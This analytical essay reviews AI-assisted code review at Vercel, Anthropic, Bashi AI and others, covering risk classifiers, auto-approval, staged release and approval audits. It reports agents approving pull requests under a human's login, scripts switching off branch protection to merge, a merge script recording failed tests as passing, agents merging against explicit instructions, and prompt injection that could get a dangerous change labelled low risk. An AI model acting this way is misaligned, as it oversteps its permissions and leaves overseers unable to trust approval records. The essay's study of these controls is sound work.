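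### How the classifier decides

Vercel's risk classifier uses Gemini, Google's language model, to read a change's title, description and code and label it high or low risk. High risk covers authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. Low risk covers visual changes, documentation, tests, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and features behind a flag that is turned off.

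The classifier has to quote lines from the change, then explain its reasoning, then give the label. A language model writes its answer in order, so a label at the end can depend on the quoted evidence, while an explanation written after the label might only justify a guess.

The classifier rates a change low risk by default when it finds no evidence of risk. Vercel tuned it to favor false alarms over missed risks, which helps with ambiguous changes but not when the danger lies outside the changed lines. Suppose an engineer at the online shop tidies up a shared function that rounds numbers to two decimal places. The checkout depends on that function, but nothing in the change mentions payments, so it looks like harmless refactoring.

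Two fixed rules override the model. Any change to 100 or more files counts as high risk, and a person must review any change to a file the team has listed as protected. The second rule would protect the shop if the team had listed the file with the rounding function. Treating tests as low risk is more questionable. RADAR, by contrast, is meant to keep agents from changing tests without human oversight.

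The model has no tools, so it can't run code or open files. Ordinary software turns its label into an approval or a warning comment, and sends the change to a person if the model fails. Someone who hides instructions in a change can therefore influence only the label, but that may be enough to get the change approved. Phamous and colleagues describe the worst case as "one low-risk PR getting auto-approved". This understates the risk, because a successful attack would get a dangerous change labelled low risk. Their best protection is probably the rule that changes from first-time contributors and other untrusted authors never qualify for automatic approval.

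### Three phases and three stopping rules

Vercel introduced the classifier in three stages. In the first stage, it labelled every change but had no effect on merging. The team compared the labels with its own judgement and spent about three weeks revising the prompt. In the second, an agent posted each label and its reasons on the pull request, where engineers could dispute it by clicking a link marked "Incorrect?". In the third, the agent approved low-risk changes automatically, while high-risk changes still needed human review. Authors could ask for a review of any change.

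The first two phases let the team find the classifier's mistakes while they were still harmless. However, the link is probably better at catching trivial changes labelled high-risk than dangerous changes labelled low-risk. An engineer who has to wait for an unnecessary review has a reason to complain, but one who quickly merges a dangerous change may never notice that the label was wrong.

Before the trial began, the team also decided what would end it:

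- a revert rate above 5.1%, three times the normal 1.7%
- more than 7.2 rollbacks a week, which Vercel describes as three times the normal number
- a negative turn in the team's opinion of the policy

Setting limits in advance is good practice, because a team that enjoys faster merges may otherwise excuse a bad result. But these limits were loose. The first would have allowed 34 reverts among the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review. People seldom revert such changes, so their revert rate could have risen more than tenfold without ending the trial. Phamous and colleagues also mention a 1% safety threshold for these changes, which is a much better safeguard, but they don't list it among the stopping rules.

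### What the revert counts can show

Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 (0.39%) that people reviewed. Phamous and colleagues correctly conclude that skipping review "made no measurable difference", but a trial of this size was unlikely to detect one.

The upper end of a 95% Wilson interval is the usual estimate of the highest plausible rate when the observed count is zero. With no events in n changes, it equals 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84), where 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. For 671 changes with no reverts, the upper end is 0.57%, or nearly four reverts. The interval for the reviewed changes runs from about 0.1% to 1.4%, so the two intervals overlap.

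Fisher's exact test assumes that review made no difference, so the two reverts were equally likely to fall on any two of the 1,184 low-risk changes. The chance that both would fall in the reviewed group is (513 ÷ 1,184) × (512 ÷ 1,183), or about 0.19, so a result this favourable to skipping review would turn up about one time in five by luck alone. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about 14 fewer reverts per 1,000 unreviewed changes to 2 or 3 more. The trial makes a severe rise in reverts unlikely, but an extra 2 or 3 would still be a large increase on a rate of about 4 per 1,000. Vercel would need about 5,800 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.4% to 0.8%. At 400 changes a week, that would take more than six months even if every change were low risk.

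Authors also chose whether to ask for a review, a problem that more data wouldn't fix. Phamous and colleagues call the reviewed changes a control group, but authors probably asked for help with the changes they were least sure about. The same selection effect makes the ratios from Adams and colleagues at Meta hard to interpret. If the 671 unreviewed changes were safer to begin with, review could have helped the other 513 without showing up in the comparison.

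As at Meta, a revert count leaves out faults that nobody noticed or that an engineer fixed with a new change. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined AI-written pull requests that merged without comments in popular Python projects. Many made the code substantially more complex or added quality problems. Such harm makes later work slower and riskier but rarely leads to a revert.

The revert counts are evidence that the classifier can sort changes by risk. Two of the 1,184 changes it rated low-risk were reverted, or 0.17%, which is a tenth of the repository's normal rate. At the normal rate, about 20 would have been reverted, so chance can't explain the gap, although recent changes have had less time to cause trouble.

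### Rollbacks and speed

Rollbacks of the running site fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week. The team traced each one to the change responsible, and none came from an automatically approved change. That finding is more informative than the fall, which could be luck. Phamous and colleagues don't give the trial's length, but at 400 changes a week it probably lasted about a month. It would then have had about 8 rollbacks instead of the normal 11, and chance alone would produce 8 or fewer in about one month in five. The normal rate is also uncertain, because a limit of 7.2 implies 2.4 rollbacks a week, not 2.8.

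The evidence on speed is much stronger. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. The median was half an hour for unreviewed changes and 2.3 hours for reviewed ones, so a typical review didn't take long. Most of the delay came from a minority of changes that waited for days. Merges per active author rose from 2.6 to 3.8 a week, and the busiest time for merging moved from mid-afternoon to the hours between 6 and 10 p.m. The later hours suit the authors, but fewer colleagues may be at work when a fault appears.

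The headline figure of 58% is hard to reconcile with the reported counts. Among low-risk changes, 671 of 1,184 (57%) skipped review. The share among all changes must have been lower, because every high-risk change needed a reviewer. Phamous and colleagues mention 261 high-risk changes elsewhere, and if these came from the same period, about 46% of all changes skipped review. The 58% may cover only low-risk changes, or it may come from a later period when change authors asked for fewer reviews.

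### The classifier's misses

The classifier marks 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk. The other 7% and 8% can skip review unless a fixed rule catches them. If authors request reviews for these changes as often as for other low-risk changes, four or five of every 100 security changes will merge without review. Vercel gives no such figures for authentication or payments, where a missed high-risk change could do as much harm.

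Human reviewers also miss faults. The only rollback connected to an incident followed a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier correctly labelled the change high risk, but a person reviewed, approved and merged it. Some faults are hard to spot by reading the code because they depend on conditions on the live system. Vercel's *Agent responsibly* gives the example of a database query that passes every test but scans every row in production. The article recommends gradual releases that roll back automatically, which can catch such a fault even if no one has read the code.

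Without a reviewer, the author is the last person who might read the change. According to the same article, engineers who put their name on a pull request are confirming that they have read and understood it. This rule relies on honesty and patience as much as PyTorch's does.

### Was mandatory review "theater"?

Phamous and colleagues conclude that mandatory review "was already theater", because 52% of reviews produced nothing. Silent approval is certainly common. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026), which covers 77,949 merged pull requests in 261 repositories, found that 62% of approvals contained no words. In the same repositories, the share had risen by 8.5 percentage points since 2022. (Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes reviewers on the code, so it benefits from the impression that they aren't reading it.)

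Reviewers also miss many bugs even when they try. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla in which reviewers missed bugs in the changes they approved in 54% of reviews. At Microsoft, only 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect.

But 48% of Vercel's reviews did produce something. As with the 502 approvals at Socket, silence in the rest doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless. The trial's figures suggest that review was still somewhat useful. Reviewers formally requested changes on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests. This percentage seems to include the ones that nobody reviewed, since the revert rate of 0.2% listed beside it matches 2 reverts among all 1,184. If so, reviewers requested changes on about 11 of the 513 they reviewed, or 2.1%, compared with only 2 reverts. Some of these requests may have been about style, but others may have prevented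 faults that a revert count would never include.

Finding bugs may not be the main reason for review. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, endorses David Poll's argument that review is mainly for deciding whether a change belongs in the product. Phamous and colleagues similarly distinguish alignment (agreeing on what to build) from verification (confirming that it works), and argue that most changes in a mature codebase need only verification. However, their classifier sorts changes by risk, and a low-risk change can still need agreement. For example, the classifier could treat a new banner on the shop's home page as a harmless visual change even if nobody else wanted it there.

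A reviewer who leaves no comments can also affect how authors behave. Authors may test their code more carefully if they expect a colleague to read it, and that benefit doesn't show up in the comments. The habit could last for a while after the review requirement is dropped, so a trial of a few weeks would probably miss the loss. Reading other people's changes also spreads knowledge. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* describes review threads as a place where junior engineers learn the history behind odd pieces of code. At Vercel, the average reviewer went from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5, and so saw much less of their colleagues' work.

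The best argument for the policy is that reviewers spent the time they saved on riskier changes. They began reviewing large, high-risk changes after 9 hours, compared with 24.7 hours before. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. The classifier's warnings may have prompted some of those concerns, and Vercel doesn't report how many turned out to be real. Even so, moving attention from documentation fixes to security changes is probably worthwhile. Vercel had good reason to stop requiring review of low-risk changes, but its evidence doesn't justify calling the old reviews theater.

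The policy still let authors request review, and they did so for 43% of low-risk changes. Of those reviews, 30% contained comments. The results therefore apply to optional review, and a team that removed the option could do worse.

### Vercel's other code, and results elsewhere

Vercel planned to extend the policy to more repositories, but it is stricter with some other code. In *Building a software factory for AI SDK*, Grammel and Dodds (2026) describe how agents maintain a public library that developers download over 20 million times a week. By August, agents were writing 25% to 35% of the merged pull requests, but a person still reviewed and merged every change. Grammel and Dodds call human accountability "the core of trust", although Dodds also co-wrote the April report. The two policies are compatible because Vercel can replace a faulty version of its own website for everyone at once,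 whereas a faulty library stays in other companies' applications until they update it.

Duolingo, the language-learning company, has taken a smaller step. Its risk score and automatic approval cover 10% of pull requests and have halved the time developers wait, according to the abstract of Duolingo engineer Sarah Deitke's QCon London talk, *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI* (2026). Deitke also reports that the time to merge fell from 18 hours to 12 without an increase in defects.

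Automatic approval of 10% of changes is unlikely to explain all of that improvement. If the 18 and 12 hours are averages, those changes would have to have averaged at least 60 hours before to account for the whole six-hour fall. Reviewers may have reached the remaining changes sooner, or Duolingo's training programme may have helped. The stable defect rate is weak evidence about the unreviewed changes. Doubling their defect rate would raise the overall rate by only about a tenth if they were originally as risky as the rest, and by less if they were safer.

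Customer.io, which sells messaging software, reports a result similar to Vercel's. Bates writes in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the company had no production incidents after 500 AI-approved changes. By the same formula, the true rate could still be as high as 0.76%, or nearly four incidents in 500 changes. Incidents are usually rarer than reverts, so a team could easily see none in 500 changes even if dropping human review had doubled the risk.

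## Anthropic's Claude Code team: from review to staged release

Vercel's classifier decides whether a change needs a human reviewer. The team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes a similar decision, but agents check each change several times beforehand and the team releases it to users gradually afterwards. Wang (2026) describes the process in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, a post written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. Anthropic also sells the reviewing agents, so it has an interest in the result.

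The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each change, how much they comment and how long changes wait for them. It also tracks reverts and incidents, to check that the time people save on reading changes doesn't go to repairs.

### From the agent's machine to users

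Suppose the online shop uses this process, and an agent has just fixed the failed payments in yen. Before opening a pull request, the agent runs the tests and the build and shows the results. A second agent then reviews the change in a new session.

The value of this step depends on the tests. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, prefers end-to-end tests, because a test of one small part can pass while the feature is broken if the code and the test are both based on a misunderstanding of the task. He also recommends property tests, in which the test's author states a rule that must always hold and software generates thousands of inputs that might break it. The shop's rule could be that a full refund returns exactly what the customer paid. The generated inputs could include purchases in Kuwaiti dinars even if the agent had accounted only for yen.

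Once the pull request is open, CI runs and several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and those that pass the vote appear on the pull request in order of severity. A separate review checks for security problems. A failed CI check or an open finding from either review blocks the merge.

A risk classifier then decides whether a change needs approval from zero, one or two people. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), changes to billing, the auto-updater and CI files always need a person's approval, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. These exceptions are sensible, since a fault in the auto-updater could stop the company from delivering the fix, and CI files control the other checks.

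The merge queue repeats the checks on the latest version of the codebase. After the merge, the new code stays behind a feature flag while Anthropic's employees use it. It then goes to users on the "latest" release channel, and later to those on the "stable" channel. The team's motto is "You land it, you own it", and the change's author and the on-call engineer both watch it after the merge. If something goes wrong, they can turn off the flag, merge a fix, or revert the change.

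### What the votes add

Voting mainly removes false alarms. Suppose three agents vote on each finding and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right 89.6% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 80%, the same as a single agent, if they always make the same mistakes. Voting can't recover a bug that none of the bug-hunting agents reported.

The published accuracy figures have the same limit. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. That suggests few false alarms, although some engineers may have ignored doubtful findings without marking them. The figure doesn't measure missed bugs, so a reviewer that reported one real bug and overlooked nine would still have a perfect score.

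The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced the system. The agents reported issues in 84% of pull requests of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those under 50 lines. A review took about 20 minutes and usually cost $15 to $25, roughly what Socket's whole factory spent per merge on its sampled day.

paddo's main objection is that every reviewer in the process is Claude, so all the voters could share a blind spot. In paddo's own replays of past changes, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while a Gemini model passed them every time. paddo also checked 51 cases in which another company's model reviewed a change after Claude had. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude accepted as real, and in 29 it found a serious one, such as a refund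 counted twice.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The serious bugs came from only about 10 changes, and one pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 cases. Some of the code had also changed between the two reviews. Most importantly, paddo didn't compare the second model with another review by Claude, which might also have found more bugs. In Song's experiment, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many errors as one by GPT-5.4 and one by Claude. paddo also used single reviews at medium effort, whereas Anthropic uses several agents to look for bugs. Still, adding a second company's model costs little, and nothing published about Anthropic's voters shows that their errors are independent.

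paddo praises two other features of the process. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, so the reviewing agent now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. The team also turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if its score improves. This does measure missed bugs, but only bugs that caused an incident somebody noticed.

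### Twice the merges and a smaller share reverted

Wang and colleagues report that the team merged more than twice as many pull requests in September 2026 as in June, and that the share it had to revert was over 40% lower. The total number of reverts could still have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have had 20% more reverts in September than in June (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The total matters because the team wants to save human time, and people spend time on each repair.

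The models changed during the same months. Anthropic released Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 in June, Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 in August, according to Latent Space's *Claude Code's Next Era* (2026). In a July conversation on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, a member of the Claude Code team called Fable a "step change" and said it could write many features in one attempt. A better model could write fewer bugs and catch more in review, so reverts might have fallen even under the old process. The mix of changes may also have shifted. For example, if agents opened more small pull requests, a smaller share of all pull requests would need reverting even if the code was no safer.

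Reverting a change is also only one of the ways this team deals with a fault. Engineers can also stop the harm by turning off a flag or merging a further fix, and if they did so more often, the share of changes reverted would fall even if faults were just as common. September's changes had also had less time to cause trouble when the post appeared in mid-October. The figures make it unlikely that faster merging led to a large increase in obvious faults, but they don't measure how much the review process contributed. They also leave out any fault that nobody traced to a particular change, and Anthropic had already had a serious case of that in the spring.

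### Three changes that made Claude Code worse

Users had complained for weeks that Claude Code was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem dated April 23, 2026, traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | In effect | Why it got through |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Tests showed a slight loss of quality, which Anthropic accepted in return for faster answers |
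| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | A bug appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour, and unrelated experiments hid it |
| An instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Weeks of internal tests showed no loss, but a broader set later did |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long pauses sometimes made the program look frozen. It told users about the change inside the product, and most kept the new default, but many felt that Claude had become less intelligent. In this case the tests had detected a loss, but the team misjudged how much users would mind.

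The second change was meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, to make resuming an old session cheaper. But a bug made the program delete it again on every later turn. Claude kept working but lost the record of why it had made earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, three kinds of automated checks, and employees' everyday use of the product.

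The third change was an instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a wider range of tests. On one test, performance was 3% lower with the word limits in place.

### Why the checks missed a slow decline

Most of these losses would be hard to spot in a canary release, where teams usually watch for signs such as errors and slow responses. A forgetful answer still arrives on time and without an error message. The lower reasoning effort would even have looked like an improvement, because responses came faster. Someone has to judge whether the work itself is worse, and users' opinions vary a lot from day to day. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from the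 usual variation.

Small losses also take a lot of testing to detect. Suppose a new instruction lowers the share of coding tasks that an agent completes from 70% to 67%. A team would need to run about 3,760 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With 500 tasks on each, chance could easily move the measured difference by five percentage points in either direction. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, but a small test suite can still pass a change that millions of people will notice over a month.

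The caching bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. An automated test that starts a new session and finishes in ten minutes would miss it, and a half-hour canary would include few or no affected sessions. A longer release would have included more, but engineers would still have needed a way to separate those sessions from the rest, because a large loss for a few users causes only a small drop in the average across all users.

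The overlapping changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline and the causes were harder to find. Comparing each release only with the version just before it can also hide a gradual decline. By March 26, the previous version already had the lower reasoning effort, so even a perfect comparison would have measured only the additional harm. Also comparing each release with a fixed older version would show the total decline.

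Employees' use of the product should have provided an early warning, but some of them used a different build from the public one. An internal experiment made the caching bug harder to reproduce. A change to how the program displays reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build.

Revert counts are a poor measure of this kind of harm. The lower reasoning effort lasted 34 days but counts as one revert, the same as a broken build undone in ten minutes. Anthropic describes the caching bug as fixed, not reverted, so it may not have counted. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that users went seven weeks without an explanation, and many assumed the problem was their own. LeadDev argues that developers need information during an incident, when they can still act on it.

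### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to keep checking the effect of individual lines. Any change that might make Claude less capable would go through wider tests, a gradual release and a soak period (time in limited use before more people receive it). Anthropic also said more of its employees would use the exact public build.

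That last promise is in tension with the process the team described in October, in which employees try new features before anyone else, because they can't do that on the public build. A company needs some staff on each version and needs to know which version each complaint is about.

Anthropic also ran its code reviewer on the pull requests that had caused the caching bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 didn't find it. Anthropic therefore began letting the reviewer read additional repositories. The result supports providing more context, but it comes from one bug whose location the engineers already knew, so it doesn't show how often Opus 4.7 would miss such bugs or raise false alarms on harmless changes.

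The new tests and soak periods would probably have caught the instruction to write less, and perhaps the caching bug. They would have been less likely to prevent the change in reasoning effort, because Anthropic already had evidence of a loss and accepted it. A slow release to a random group of users would have helped only if the company had asked them whether the faster answers were worth the loss.

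### Claude Ship: the process as a product

In November 2026 Anthropic began selling much of this process to other teams. Its *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes three agents, including Code Review and PR Steward. Code Review, which was already on general sale, looks for bugs. PR Steward, still in beta, repairs failed checks, resolves conflicts between changes and responds to reviewers' comments. After each update it explains how to undo the changes, and it is designed not to approve or merge anything.

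Claude Approvals, also in beta, can approve a change if a policy written by the team allows it. The policy is a file in the repository, and it can use Code Review's findings or a risk classifier that the team describes in ordinary language. In March, Anthropic had said that approval was "still a human call", but eight months later it was selling an agent that can approve changes. Each team chooses how much authority to give the agent, but Barnes and colleagues warned about this sort of gradual extension.

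*Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic recommends most customers first run Claude Approvals in an observe-only mode. Vercel's trial began in much the same way. Observing is most useful if engineers examine the changes the agent would have approved, since those changes would no longer get human review once the agent could approve them.

Programmers can start without an administrator by typing `/ship`. Claude then commits the pending work, opens a pull request, reviews it, fixes the problems it considers valid and watches the pull request for up to seven days. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) lists some built-in limits. The command doesn't commit files that look like passwords or other secrets, or files that set rules for agents or CI. By default, it reads comments only from the programmer, people with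 permission to change the code, and Anthropic's GitHub app. This makes it harder for a stranger to slip in instructions.

The repository's settings still determine whether a person must approve a change. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* tells teams to set up branch protection that requires approval from a code owner, someone responsible for that part of the codebase. A team should protect the policy file the same way, or an agent could merge a looser policy and then approve its own later changes under it.

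In its launch post, Anthropic repeats the Claude Code team's figures on merges and reverts but notes that Claude's review is only one layer of the process. A customer that buys the agents but has weak tests, no feature flags and no gradual release shouldn't expect the same result.

### Should people still read the code?

Osmani, Lunt and Wang argue that it is better to ask what could go wrong with code and which check would catch it than to ask whether a person read it. Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, goes further in *The End of Code Review* (2026), arguing that agents can meet every goal of review at lower cost and that requiring people to review code written by agents is a dead end. Surveyed developers tend to prefer tools that raise issues but leave the decision to people.

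The paper's evidence on agents' ability comes from earlier studies. On SWE-bench, a set of real bugs and requests from Python projects, the share of tasks that agents solved rose from under 2% to more than 70% by late 2025. But SWE-bench measures whether an agent can write a change that passes the tests, while a reviewer has to find problems that the tests missed, such as the caching bug. The studies of code review are more relevant, and they found agents' comments comparable to those of trained reviewers on many changes.

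Monperrus's claim that human review is weak is better supported. The paper cites Microsoft research that concluded reviewers rarely find deep faults in logic, and it argues that they are even less likely to find them in long, plausible code written by an agent. Anthropic's caching bug got past both human and automated review, so it supports adding better checks more than replacing people with agents.

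Monperrus partly overstates the argument about cost by calling agents' reviews instantaneous and deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same result. Anthropic's agent reviews took 20 minutes on average in March, and a language model can give different answers to the same question. They are still much faster than a colleague who takes a day to reply, and Monperrus is right that human reviewers can't keep up if agents multiply the number of changes. But a team can slow the agents down or have people review only the riskier changes.

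Monperrus would keep human approval only for high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible. Anthropic's team already does something close to this with its risk tiers, so the proposal is milder than the paper's title suggests. In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026), who no longer reads code, also makes an exception for critical systems. The practical dispute is over how many changes count as risky, and who or what decides.

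Leaving the decision to people also has a weakness, because they may not have enough time or knowledge to make it. Anthropic's Code Review leaves the decision to them, since its findings "don't approve or block" a pull request, according to the product's documentation, *Code Review*. But a reviewer as busy as the one at Socket may come to approve whatever the tool doesn't flag, which leaves most of the decisions to the agent. Human judgement is more useful when people have fewer changes to decide on and can send one back without delaying everyone else.

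Review also spreads knowledge, which research cited by Monperrus found to be one of its main benefits. The case for replacing human reviewers is weakest here, because an agent that finds more bugs doesn't make up for the knowledge people would lose. The Claude Code team now says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

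Monperrus proposes that agents write explanations when changes merge, and that teams use pair programming and mentoring to replace the lost conversations. Explanations on demand may well serve a newcomer better than a hurried comment from a busy colleague. They help less when the agent is wrong, because the reader needs some independent knowledge to notice. Anthropic's caching bug involved three parts of its system and took more than a week to trace, and an engineer's broad understanding could save days in that kind of search. Few people understand all of a large codebase, though, so the loss may be smaller than it seems. A team could find out by planting faults in a practice copy of its system and comparing how long engineers take to find them in code that colleagues have read and in code that only agents have read.

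## Who approved the change: the Bashi AI audit

The Claude Code team never counts an agent's approval as a person's, but a team can apply that rule only if its records distinguish the two. In *Who Approved This?*, Adam Manji describes how the records failed to do so at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software, where he is technical lead. In the first half of October 2026, the company merged 263 pull requests into its main codebase, excluding routine updates by a bot. Each had an approval from an account other than its author's, as the company's rules required. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's GitHub login, and GitHub recorded it as an ordinary approval by Manji.

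### How agents came to approve in Manji's name

Bashi's engineering team consists of Manji and two software engineers, all of whom use agents. Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code at once. One session kept track of the work and merged finished changes, while another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and relayed approvals. No agent had its own GitHub account, so each session acted under the account of the person running it.

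An engineer's pull request needed approval from someone else, and Manji could give it. The reviewing session read the code and usually ran a script that submitted Manji's approval if every check had passed on the latest version. Manji had set up the process this way, and nobody had broken in or tricked an agent.

Sometimes Manji had decided to accept a change and the agent session only relayed the decision. At other times Manji left the decision to a session with instructions to look hard for faults. Nobody recorded which approvals were which, and GitHub stores only the account, the version approved, the verdict and the time in both cases. Nobody can now tell how many of the 71 changes went in without a human decision. Of the 71, 57 carried signs that an agent had helped write the code. For those changes, the record showed one person checking another's work, although another agent had submitted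 the approval.

### How the audit worked

Manji examined all 786 pull requests that Bashi merged between July 21 and October 16. The audit checked whether someone other than the author had approved the final version of each one before the merge, and whether the required tests had passed on that version by then. It used GitHub's stored records and didn't assume that GitHub had enforced the rules, so it could also find merges made while enforcement was off.

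Manji then searched about 2,240 saved session files for commands that approve or merge, and matched each command to an event on GitHub. The files went back only to mid-September, because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days. From September 28, when the team began working under the approval rule, Manji's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and sessions had submitted all 86 approvals. A hand check of a small sample, 15 matched approvals, found no mistakes, and Manji also confirms that the team worked this way.

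The engineers' session files weren't available, so some of the 192 merges approved by an engineer's account may also have lacked a careful human reader. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked their findings and decided. This engineer usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line". An outside check would be valuable because Manji manages both engineers, directed most of the agents and used Claude to help analyse the data, but no auditor has yet assessed the evidence.

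### What happened where the rules didn't reach

Agents could also turn the rules off, because Manji's login had administrator rights. On September 29, a script run by an agent set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Over the next two days, during urgent security repairs, scripts repeatedly lifted the rule for administrators, merged a change and put the rule back. In all, 17 merges that week broke the company's policy. People or agents later approved 13 of them, but never the other four.

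The team had declared an emergency before all but the first of these merges, so the agents weren't simply ignoring their instructions. Agents made every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the session files. On October 1, with enforcement off, the merge script was the only check left, and it read a summary status instead of the required test's result. It recorded four merges as passing, although three had failed and the fourth hadn't been tested.

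Two weeks later, an agent merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds. They formed a stack, in which each change builds on the one before, and the agent was combining them before merging the result into the main codebase. Branch protection didn't cover these intermediate merges. Each merge altered the next pull request in the stack, so six of the approvals no longer matched the code, and tests on the new versions started 8 to 11 minutes too late. No harm followed, because the tests passed and an engineer approved the combined change before it reached the main codebase. But GitHub's history attributes all seven merges to the technical lead, although the agent made them.

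*Who Approved This?* reports a gap in the company's evidence but does not measure whether the 71 changes were worse than the others. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached production. Manji didn't count their faults or compare their revert rate with that of the other 192, so it is unclear whether the gap let more bugs through.

The engineers' own examples suggest what a missing reviewer might have caught. One engineer found a test that had passed in CI but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's machine. The engineer also approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub doesn't take conditions into account, so it recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes merged through Manji's account without the fix. Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside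 the code, such as real data.

### What a second person is for

Bashi's rule is a form of separation of duties, which means dividing a process so that no one person controls all of it. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) gives two reasons for it: one person is more likely to cheat than two are to conspire, and more likely to make a mistake than two are to make the same one.

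Suppose an engineer at the online shop changes the rounding code so that leftover fractions of a penny collect in the engineer's own bank account. If a colleague has to approve the change, the engineer must fool the colleague or recruit an accomplice. But if the colleague's agent can approve it, the engineer only has to get the change past a model, and may be able to try several versions until one works. The record will name the colleague as the approver, even though the colleague may never hear of the change.

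The protection against honest mistakes also weakens, because agents tend to miss the same errors, as they did in Song's experiment. An agent's review can still catch bugs, and Bashi's script did not approve changes whose tests had failed. But the company was relying on the judgement of two people, and it could no longer show that even one person had assessed a change.

A login that can both approve changes and suspend the approval rule also creates the risk that auditors call management override. Any administrator with such a login could have misused it before agents existed, but at Bashi, agents made its use a routine part of the week.

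### Putting the decision beyond an agent's reach

Manji recommends giving agents their own identities, as Roblox does. The rule that counts approvals must also exclude agents, because on GitHub an account that can open pull requests can also review them. A team can list only people as code owners and require a code owner's approval for each merge. Agents can then still comment, but their approvals don't satisfy the rule.

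People must also keep their own logins away from their agents, because an agent with a code owner's login can approve changes as that person. A log of who decided what would add little if agents could write to it, since an agent could record a decision that nobody made. Only people should be able to change the protection settings, because an agent that could edit a rule could bypass it. The rules should cover every branch where the team wants evidence, including intermediate branches in a stack.

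Three days after the study ended, Bashi had made almost none of these changes, so its experience is not evidence of how well they work. It does show how little written instructions achieve. In August, an agent merged two pull requests after Manji had told it to do research and take no action. Nothing enforced 35 of the 45 corrections that the team later wrote down for its agents.

The same thing happened to Duncan Grazier, who works alone on a software product called Whelk. *Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes a file of instructions that told agents never to merge. On September 24 an agent merged a change anyway. Four days later Grazier replaced the instruction with a server permission that refuses any agent's request to merge, and by mid-November no agent had merged again. A rule against adding code comments stayed in the file as text, and agents added about 1,200 comments in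 seven weeks.

The comparison makes sense, although this is one person's account of one project, and breaking a rule about comments is much less serious than merging. A written rule is only part of what a model reads, and the model may make an exception to it, whereas the server applies its rule whatever the reason. Grazier also reserves other decisions for a person, including which task comes next and whether a task is finished. Agents can't answer their own questions about the work or start a release.

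The permission guarantees only that a person requests the merge, not that the person reads the change, as the 502 approvals at Socket suggest. To help with careful reading, Grazier works on one branch at a time and limits each to 1,500 hand-written lines, accepting that the product can grow only as fast as one person can read this way. Nobody else works on the project, so no second person can catch Grazier's own mistakes.

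### Copilot's approvals

A team can also let an agent approve changes under the agent's own name. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced this option on September 1 for Copilot, the company's AI assistant. Every Copilot review now includes an opinion on whether the change is ready to approve. The opinion alone doesn't affect merging, but an administrator can allow Copilot to submit approvals that count towards the number a repository requires.

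The feature is in public preview and is off by default. A company can forbid it everywhere, or leave the choice to the people who run its organisations and repositories. Repository administrators can also limit which file paths Copilot can approve changes to, so the online shop could let it approve changes to documentation but not to the checkout. If anyone adds code after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval, as it would a person's.

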